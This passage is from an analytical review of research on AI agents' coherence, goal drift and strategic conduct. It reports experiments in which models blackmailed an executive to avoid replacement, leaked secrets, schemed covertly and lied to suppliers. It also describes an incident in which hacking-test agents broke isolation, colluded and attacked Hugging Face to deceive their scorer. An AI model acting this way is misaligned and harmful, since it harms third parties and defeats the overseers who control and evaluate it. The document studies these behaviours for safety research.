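In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) changed the outcomes instead of the wording. If a model prefers a parrot to a bicycle, it should also prefer a healthy, tame parrot to the same bicycle. The researchers took statements from the earlier study and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. They kept 100 of these seven-step "ladders" after checking that another model, GPT-5.5, could reliably put the steps in order.

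The tested models then compared every step with each of 30 unrelated statements 20 times. A ladder passed against a given statement if the share of comparisons won never fell from one step to the next.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model did worse than the middle one, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than both larger ones without it. One small dip in a model's share of wins is enough to fail this test, so a model that fails could still have roughly sensible preferences. But a model that always rejects all seven versions of an outcome would pass, because its share of wins never falls.

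In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) cite both studies and conclude that coherence improves with scale and training. They note that developers now train models to behave the same way when prompts differ only in an irrelevant detail. If this training works, newer models may become more consistent for reasons that have little to do with their size.

Both experiments record what models say they prefer. A model could rank parrots and bicycles perfectly and still leave its vending machine empty.

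### Are their forecasts consistent?

Planning by consequences also requires estimates of what is likely to happen, and these can contradict each other too. Suppose a model assigns a 60% chance to a share price rising and a 60% chance to it not rising. It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the price rises, and another 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. Selling it both tickets would be what economists call a Dutch book, because the seller would collect $1.20, pay out $1 and be certain of a profit.

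*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) calculated the largest guaranteed profit of this kind from models' forecasts of share returns. The forecasts were substantially incoherent, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the incoherence tenfold. The study tested forecasts, not preferences, but its result supports the suspicion that models that are consistent under one prompt may not be under another.

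*Latent Coherence* (2026) reports a test of a related rule. If there is a 30% chance of rain, and a delivery has a 50% chance of being late in the rain and a 10% chance otherwise, the overall chance of a late delivery must be 22%. Seven frontier models differed about 4.5-fold in how well their estimates obeyed this rule. Persistent contradictions were tied to particular questions and unrelated to the length of the reasoning. This is compatible with the finding by Hägele and colleagues, because a model can give the same contradictory pair of estimates every time.

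### Do models use the abilities they have?

A model with orderly preferences and forecasts might still make little effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available abilities and resources to achieve a given goal. They calculate it as

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the model's abilities − random result)

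In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. Suppose random choices give an average height of 15 cm, and the model could reach 17.5 cm if it used its abilities fully but reaches only 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. A weak model can still score 1 if it uses its abilities fully.

The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and every measurement contained random error, so a careful builder would measure each block several times. Everitt and colleagues first tested how well each model could estimate the height of one block, then used its errors to simulate how high a tower it should be able to build. In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes while random actions and excerpts from Wikipedia interrupted the work.

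Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each model 30 times for every combination of task and number of blocks. Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Every model took significantly fewer measurements when estimating the blocks' heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without doing so.

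Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked in much the same order on all the main tasks, but their goal-directedness scores were only weakly related to how well they performed. GPT-4o, for example, was almost perfect at building a tower to a given specification, but no better than the others when it also had to plan the tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but the model still fell short of what its abilities allowed.

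The researchers could not include reasoning models, which often invented the results of their actions. Training may also have taught the tested models to keep their answers short, which would discourage repeated measurement. More generally, it is hard to separate effort from ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may fail consistently because it lacks a skill rather than direction. That study therefore combined tests of behaviour with a search for information about the goal in the model's internal representations. Its agent coped well with tasks requiring intermediate goals, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals could influence it.

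### Do agents drift away from their goals?

Many AutoGPT runs drifted from one topic to the next. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured such drift by putting an agent in charge of a simulated investment fund. Its goal was either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and it could not do both. It then received news reports and investor emails that pressured it towards the other goal but never contained an order to switch.

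The researchers compared the agent's investments under pressure with those it made without pressure. If it normally put 80% of its available budget into the right shares but only 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. They ran each test 20 times with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

When the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. The two stronger models, Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted more than the two weaker ones. When the goal was to reduce emissions, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" almost eliminated the drift, so much of it depended on how firmly the prompt stated the goal.

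In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit first as a means of reducing emissions later, notice when that phase was over, and then switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 steps. Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. All the models were worse at selling old shares than at buying the right new ones.

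Arike and colleagues also tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the first phase with a meaningless message of the same length, the agents drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction explained little. When they replaced the agents' earlier replies with nonsense but kept the rest of the conversation, the agents drifted more. They concluded that agents tend to repeat the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. Sinha and colleagues saw a similar effect in a running-total task, where earlier mistakes led to more mistakes.

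Sonnet's record here is surprising, since the same model ran the vending machine business that ended with a report to the FBI. That run went wrong because Sonnet had a false belief about a delivery, whereas the trading simulation gave it accurate information about its shares. An agent may remember its goal and still act incoherently because it is wrong about its situation.

### Newer agents can inherit drift

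*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted during 30 steps of pressure. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still did.

The newer models were less reliable when they took over from a weaker one. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini manage the fund for 30 steps, during which it drifted, and then had another model continue for ten. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually recognised the correct goal but had trouble getting back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to it consistently.

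In a longer test where the goal changed, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into the right shares but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. The researchers count this as drift because the prompt explicitly required the agent to use its whole budget, including existing holdings. When they removed that requirement from a simpler test, GPT-5 mini also did worse, so some apparent drift may come from unclear instructions.

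An agent can face the same problem without a change of model. After a bad week, its records are full of bad decisions, and it has to judge them against the goal rather than continue the pattern. The test with the weaker agent's history is therefore a better guide to long runs than the clean 30-step test. Arike and colleagues had already advised against using their simulation to compare future models, because it was too easy for the best ones.

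*Drift No More?* (2025) describes conversations in which drift levelled off after a number of turns instead of growing without limit, and in which simple reminders of the goal reduced it. Such reminders also often worked on Andon Labs' shopkeeping agents.

### Whether the results conflict

| Study | Sense of coherence | Result for more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Sohl-Dickstein | How single-minded an entity seems to people | Lower |
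| Hägele and colleagues | Whether repeated attempts go wrong in the same way | Mixed |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Whether choices between fixed outcomes form an order | Higher |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Whether that order holds when outcomes get better or worse | No steady gain with size, but a gain with reasoning |
| Andrews and Sarkar | Whether probabilities fit together | Substantial incoherence, no trend with capability reported |
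| Everitt and colleagues | Whether a model uses its abilities for the goal | Weak relationship |
| Arike and colleagues, Menon and colleagues | Whether an agent keeps to its goal | Less drift in newer models, unless they inherit it |

Most of these results are compatible. A newer agent can keep to its goal for longer and complete more tasks, while the failures that remain differ from one run to the next. It can also rank outcomes in a sensible order and still fail to measure a block twice.

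The clearest disagreement is over preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences became more consistent as models grew, whereas Ajayi and colleagues found that the full-sized GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller version. The second test is harder, because a model can rank a fixed list consistently without applying the same values to new versions of the items. Mazeika and colleagues also tested models with a much wider range of abilities. Consistency may rise quickly among weak models and then depend more on training than on size.

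Reasoning before answering helped in several of these experiments, including some where using a larger model did not. It made preferences more consistent and usually made agents better at resisting a bad history. For an agent that has to work for months, how its developers trained it to reason may therefore matter more than its size.

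## Does strategic conduct come from the open-ended goal or from training?

Three things could have led Opus 5.5 to send a supplier a price list it had made up. Its prompt told it to make as much money as possible. Anthropic's training may have given it a tendency to pursue goals in this way. The situation also rewarded a good bluff.

These explanations of consequentialist behaviour can all be partly true, but they predict different things. If the wording of the goal causes the behaviour, the behaviour should fade when the same model gets a bounded version of the job. If training causes it, different models should behave differently under the same prompt. If the situation causes it, the behaviour should depend mainly on the obstacles, opportunities and penalties the agent meets.

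### Drexler's argument about bounded tasks

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) argues that very capable AI need not pursue power, because whether it does depends on the kind of goal it has. He starts from two ideas of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal, and the second is that many different goals lead to the same subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help with nearly everything.

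Drexler uses the first idea to limit the second. If great intelligence can serve any goal, it can also serve a small one, such as translating a sentence. Acquiring money or preventing its own shutdown wouldn't help a program translate. Such efforts would waste resources, so training it for efficiency would tend to remove them. Drexler thinks practically all useful work consists of tasks like this, with limited scope and duration.

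A narrow goal can still lack such limits. Drexler recalls the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's remark that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could lead a machine to turn all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. The goal of playing a decent game in ten minutes would give it no reason to do so.

Drexler also warns that an internet-connected system driven by reinforcement learning to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts might crash a power grid to profit from a bet on falling prices. This objective is very close to "increase net worth", so by his argument, the goals that people gave AutoGPT would cause trouble once the models became good enough.

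In a follow-up four years later, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his general model fitted language models quite well, although the technology had developed in ways he had not expected. One critic objected that many people would pay for an agent that earns them money with hardly any supervision, and that a collection of bounded services does not replace such an agent. If so, people will keep giving agents open-ended goals even if most useful work doesn't require such goals.

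### Soares's argument about long tasks

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, puts more weight on ability. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he claims that an AI's weakness at long tasks and its apparent lack of desires are more or less the same fact. He says a system "wants" an outcome if it keeps reaching it from many starting points and despite many obstacles. In this sense, a chess program that wins no matter how you play "wants" to checkmate you. He makes no claim about what happens inside the program.

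Long real-world projects keep running into unexpected problems. A system that goes off in a new direction at each one will rarely finish, as many AutoGPT runs showed. Soares concludes that a system that does finish must be good at returning to its target, and that people who try to shut it down could become one more obstacle.

He adds, with less argument, that this target need not be the one the developers intended. Evolution favoured humans who passed on their genes, but humans came to want good food and their friends' admiration, and later invented birth control.

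Critics commenting on Soares's post replied that he had conflated a model's ability to achieve outcomes with the goal it pursues. They argued that the goal comes from the prompt, so a model that finds good ways to achieve one outcome will do the same for a different outcome when the user changes the prompt. One critic pointed out that people had designed the scaffolds that kept agents on course, but accepted that this would no longer be reassuring if an agent's power came mostly from reinforcement learning. Developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning since then.

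Soares's defenders answered that nobody can write a complete plan for a complicated world in advance, because it would need a branch for every possible surprise. Something has to keep working out the next step as events unfold, and they argued that anything doing this is an agent, whatever its developers call it. This is a good argument that long projects require constant replanning, but it doesn't show that the model brings its own goal to them.

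### Acting out the prompt, or responding to the situation

A more sceptical view is that models act out the role their prompt suggests. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger Zvi collects such reactions to an experiment in which models blackmailed an executive. One critic mocked researchers for being alarmed at strategic reasoning they had all but requested in their own prompt. Another reported a test in which the models' self-preservation seemed to depend on a single line of the prompt that mentioned their ability to continue pursuing their goals. Zvi replies that even if this is entirely true, people will routinely write such prompts.

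An agent's situation can affect its conduct even when the prompt doesn't suggest how to act. The vending machine simulation had no visible penalty for misconduct, so an agent that weighed consequences had little reason to hold back. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, treats the situation and the agent's own tendencies as separate causes of risk. Redwood's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* lists both the greater freedom that people give capable agents and a growing chance that the models will work against their developers.

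### The same prompt with different models

Under the same Vending-Bench prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and withheld refunds, while GPT-5.5 did neither. The prompt and the simulation cannot explain this difference, so it must come from how the developers built and trained the models.

This counts against the simple version of the acting view. If the words "whatever it takes" were enough to produce a ruthless trader, GPT-5.5 would have become one too. A defender could say training taught the two models to read the same words differently, but then training is part of the explanation.

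The comparison is weaker evidence about where the planning comes from. GPT-5.5 also had to choose suppliers and prices with later sales in mind, and it beat Opus 4.7 when the two competed. An honest agent can plan as far ahead as a dishonest one while ruling out certain methods. The open-ended goal may have led both models to plan, and their training may have determined which plans they would accept.

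### Taking the goal away

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the experiment that Zvi's critics discussed, tested the same models with different reasons for doing harm. Each of 16 models played Alex, an agent that read a fictional company's emails and could send its own. In the blackmail scenario, Alex learned that Kyle, an executive, was having an affair and was about to replace Alex with a new system. In the espionage scenario, a supposed competitor asked Alex for secret blueprints.

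Anthropic varied Alex's goal and whether Alex faced replacement. Alex either had the goal of serving American interests, which conflicted with the company's new direction, or had no stated goal. The emails either announced Alex's replacement or made clear that it would stay. Anthropic ran each combination 100 times per model.

| Model | Blackmail, goal and threat | Blackmail, threat only | Espionage, goal only |
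|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | about 0% | 76% |

Removing the goal cut the average blackmail rate across all 16 models from 62% to 33%. It almost eliminated blackmail by GPT-4.1 but made little difference to Opus 4. The wording of the goal therefore has a large effect, but its size depends on the model. The espionage rates come from a different scenario and can't be compared directly with the blackmail rates, but they show that a goal can be enough to lead to espionage without any threat.

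With neither a goal nor a threat, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one run out of 100 with Llama 4 Maverick leaked the documents. Alex still knew about the affair and could still send the blueprints, so opportunity alone was not enough.

The content of the goal mattered too. When Anthropic tested Opus 4 in the espionage scenario with eight goals, arranged in four opposing pairs, the leak rate ranged from 2% for putting ethical principles first to 84% for individual autonomy. When Opus 4 had a goal and also faced a threat, explicit rules against the harmful acts reduced blackmail from 96% to 37% and espionage from 96% to 75%.

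Anthropic asked Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test or a real company. The model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. This is some evidence against the idea that the models were only playing a part, because if Opus 4 had treated the scenario as a story with a villain, recognising the fiction should have done little to stop it. Anthropic cautions that what a model writes may not reflect what it believes.

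These rates don't measure how often agents blackmail people in practice. Anthropic repeatedly adjusted the prompts to get harmful behaviour from Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.6, and deliberately blocked the honest ways of changing Kyle's mind. It reports that models preferred ethical methods when those were available, which suggests blocking them contributed to the high rates.

The experiment also compares having a goal with having none. The goal, "Serve American interests", is open-ended. Anthropic did not test a bounded goal, such as checking a week's emails for security threats and then stopping, so the experiment does not test Drexler's claim.

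### Long-term goals in 400 scenarios

In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test of scheming, which means pursuing a goal covertly against the wishes of the people in charge. They wrote 400 scenarios in which an agent has a harmless short task and the tools to complete it. They could add a long-term goal, pressure such as a threat of termination, hints on how to pursue the goal, and notices that someone was monitoring the agent.

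Without any of these additions, their automatic monitor flagged between 22% and 32% of runs as scheming, depending on the model. Pressure alone raised the rate by two to eight percentage points. Adding a long-term goal raised it to between 74% and 81% in the four models with reported figures. Adding pressure as well made little further difference.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that strategic conduct comes from the goal, because the long-term goals themselves called for seeking power. In one example, an agent working as a security auditor at a bank has the goal of establishing "persistent access" and making the bank dependent on it so that it stays in use. An agent that pursues this goal is partly following its prompt, as ChaosGPT was. It has not had to work out for itself that power would be useful, as an agent told to "make as much money as possible" would.

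The method may also exaggerate the effect. Ruan and colleagues tried out their scenarios with a long-term goal and a light hint, and kept only those in which at least one model schemed. Their monitor also counts reasoning about a long-term objective as evidence of scheming, and a prompt that assigns such an objective makes this reasoning more likely. However, a run counts as scheming only if it also shows a sign of concealment.

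The 22% to 32% figures for runs without a goal are also doubtful because they may include false alarms. In a comparison with human judgments, the monitor found every case of scheming, but only 83.03% of the runs it flagged were real cases. Its overall accuracy was also 83.03%, so it must have flagged every run without scheming in that sample too.

Hopman, Elstner and colleagues found a very different baseline rate of scheming in *Understanding when and why agents scheme* (2026). They varied the agent, including its model and prompt, and its environment, including the stakes and degree of oversight. Elstner reports that the models hardly ever schemed in four realistic settings. The only exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which had a scheming rate of 3% in one setting. Prompt passages written to encourage agency and goal-directedness could produce high rates of scheming, but passages taken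 from scaffolds in commercial use rarely did.

Both studies indicate that a prompt's wording can push an agent into scheming, though Hopman and colleagues found that ordinary wording seldom does. The effect also varies by model. With detailed hints in SchemeArena, o1 schemed in 98% of runs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 69%, which was less often than Claude schemed when given only the long-term goal. If models simply acted out their prompts, more explicit instructions should have raised Claude's rate too.

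The oversight results are also hard to explain by the situation alone. Telling agents that someone monitored their actions, but not their reasoning, raised the scheming rate by about five points in three models. An agent that weighed the chance of being caught should have become more cautious. The researchers suggest that the notice may have drawn the models' attention to the conflict with their overseers.

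### What comparisons of training can show

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025), named after a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, examines the role of training. It compares models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as o1, with models trained mainly on human feedback, and looks for subgoals that nobody assigned, such as self-replication. This is the right question, but finished commercial models also differ in size, data and safety training, so even a clear difference between the two groups could not establish that reinforcement learning caused it.

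Successive models from one company are somewhat easier to compare. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.6 resorted to blackmail in 63% of runs with a threat but no goal, while Sonnet 3.7 did so in 1%. This difference is larger than the effect of removing the goal on most models. But Anthropic had developed the prompts using Sonnet 3.6, so they may have suited that model better.

The change from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 is more informative because Anthropic has identified one difference, the missing business training. Under the same prompt, Opus 4.8 stopped lying to suppliers but still joined price cartels. This suggests that training can add or remove a particular tactic without determining whether the agent will think strategically.

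Redwood Research expects that reinforcement learning on long tasks will make models more likely to work against their developers. Testing this forecast would require two copies of the same model, only one of which had received that training.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines about 1,300 records of the agents' work. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist.

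Every agent had the set task of breaking into a particular program through a specified weakness. An automatic scorer would check whether it had succeeded, and the instructions said that other methods would not count. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken in the intended way, so many agents had an impossible task. Some had budgets large enough to keep trying for days.

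OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, they could produce the right answer to any of their tasks without solving it. They did not think this was enough, because they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an improperly obtained answer.

The agents therefore set out to deceive the scorer. One agent divided the work into several lines of research and sent out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed on parts of theirs. When some of them found a way into Hugging Face, most of the others stopped what they were doing and joined in. About 700 agents took part. Wijk and colleagues judge that the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

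The agents wrongly believed that the scorer checked how they had obtained their answers, and hundreds of them coordinated for days to get around that check. The vending machine agents of 2025 also responded elaborately to a false belief, but they became confused, while these agents divided up the work and made progress.

OpenAI had other such incidents earlier that year. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and in June some of them gained administrator access to an internal system. These events suggest that the attack came from established habits as well as the circumstances of one test.

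### Strategy, score-seeking or both?

Much of this meets the definition of consequentialist behaviour. Nobody had asked the agents to attack another company, and the attack could not directly solve any of their tasks. It made sense only as a way to get information that might help them pass later. Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt but would teach the other agents something.

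The agents did all this to get a passing score. One of Soares's critics had suggested in 2023 that a system that earns high reward in many settings is likely to want reward, or something that regularly goes with it. Such an agent would look for a way to pass even after concluding that the real task was impossible. These agents behaved as if the score mattered more than the task, although Drexler is right that, in general, reward is a signal for adjusting a model during training and the resulting agent need not seek it.

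Wanting a high score does not by itself explain why some agents gave up their own chances for others. But the sacrifice was often small. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others that had almost used up their budgets, and told some that they had nothing to lose because the scorer would reject them anyway. Wijk and colleagues also found a general inclination to help fellow agents. An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions.

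The incident therefore shows a strategic choice of methods, very probably in pursuit of a high score. The goal is less certain because the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI redacted some information about how it trained the main model. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened such behaviour.

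About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that the investigators call "highly-persistent", and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares also depend on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, so they don't show that the internal model was more inclined to attack. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the enormous records, and they warn that it made errors and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

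The situation also mattered. Only a small minority of the agents OpenAI launched joined the message board, and most of those that did had been given an impossible task. Of the 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack, more than 90% soon took part in it. They understood that the attack was unethical and outside their task. But Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join, so the situation did not determine what every agent did.

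Drexler listed conditions that make it easier for AI systems to collude, including similar histories and objectives, repeated decisions that others can observe, and a plan that still works if some systems refuse to take part. The message board provided all of these. He also expected collusion to be harder among large numbers of systems, but the number of agents did not protect Hugging Face, perhaps because nearly all of them were copies of one model.

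### What is left of the claim about open-ended goals

Strategic behaviour evidently does not require an open-ended goal. The ExploitGym agents had a set task with a checkable result, and they carried out a larger unrequested operation than any agent that had to make money with a vending machine.

Drexler's argument still holds in a narrower form. He meant tasks with limits on duration and cost as well as scope. An agent can never honestly complete an impossible task, so in practice the task doesn't end until the budget runs out. Given several days, the agent can keep looking for new ways to pass, just as an agent with an open-ended goal can keep looking for new ways to make money. A one-hour limit and an option to report that the task was impossible might have prevented most of the trouble, but nobody has published a test of this.

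The evidence also partly supports Soares's argument. The agents kept returning to their target despite obstacles, and the target was apparently not the one OpenAI intended. But the prompts in the other experiments changed the models' behaviour so much that their goals can't all have been fixed in training.

### The experiment that is missing

The most useful comparison would give one current model an open-ended and a bounded version of the same job. In Vending-Bench, one group of agents could receive the usual instruction to make as much money as possible. The other would have to finish the year with a stated balance and gain nothing by exceeding it. The suppliers, customers, tools and length of the run would stay the same. Researchers could then count how often each group took useful steps that nobody had asked for, such as inventing quotes or trying to control a competitor's supplies.

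The bounded version should have both an easy target and a hard one. GPT-6 Astra, which averages about $15,500, could reach $5,000 without much strategy, while a target of $20,000 might lead it to cheat even though the goal is bounded. Without the hard target, researchers could mistake the effect of an easier task for the effect of a bounded goal. At $810 per simulated year, 20 runs of each of the three versions would cost about $49,000.

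Opus 5.5 would be a better model than GPT-6 Astra for measuring dishonesty, however, because Opus lied in the original version and Astra never did. Opus runs also cost less. If Opus invented as many price lists for an easy, bounded target as for the open-ended goal, the goal's wording would be unlikely to be the main cause. To separate the effect of training from that of ability, the researchers would also need versions of the model from before and after its training on long tasks, which only the developer has.
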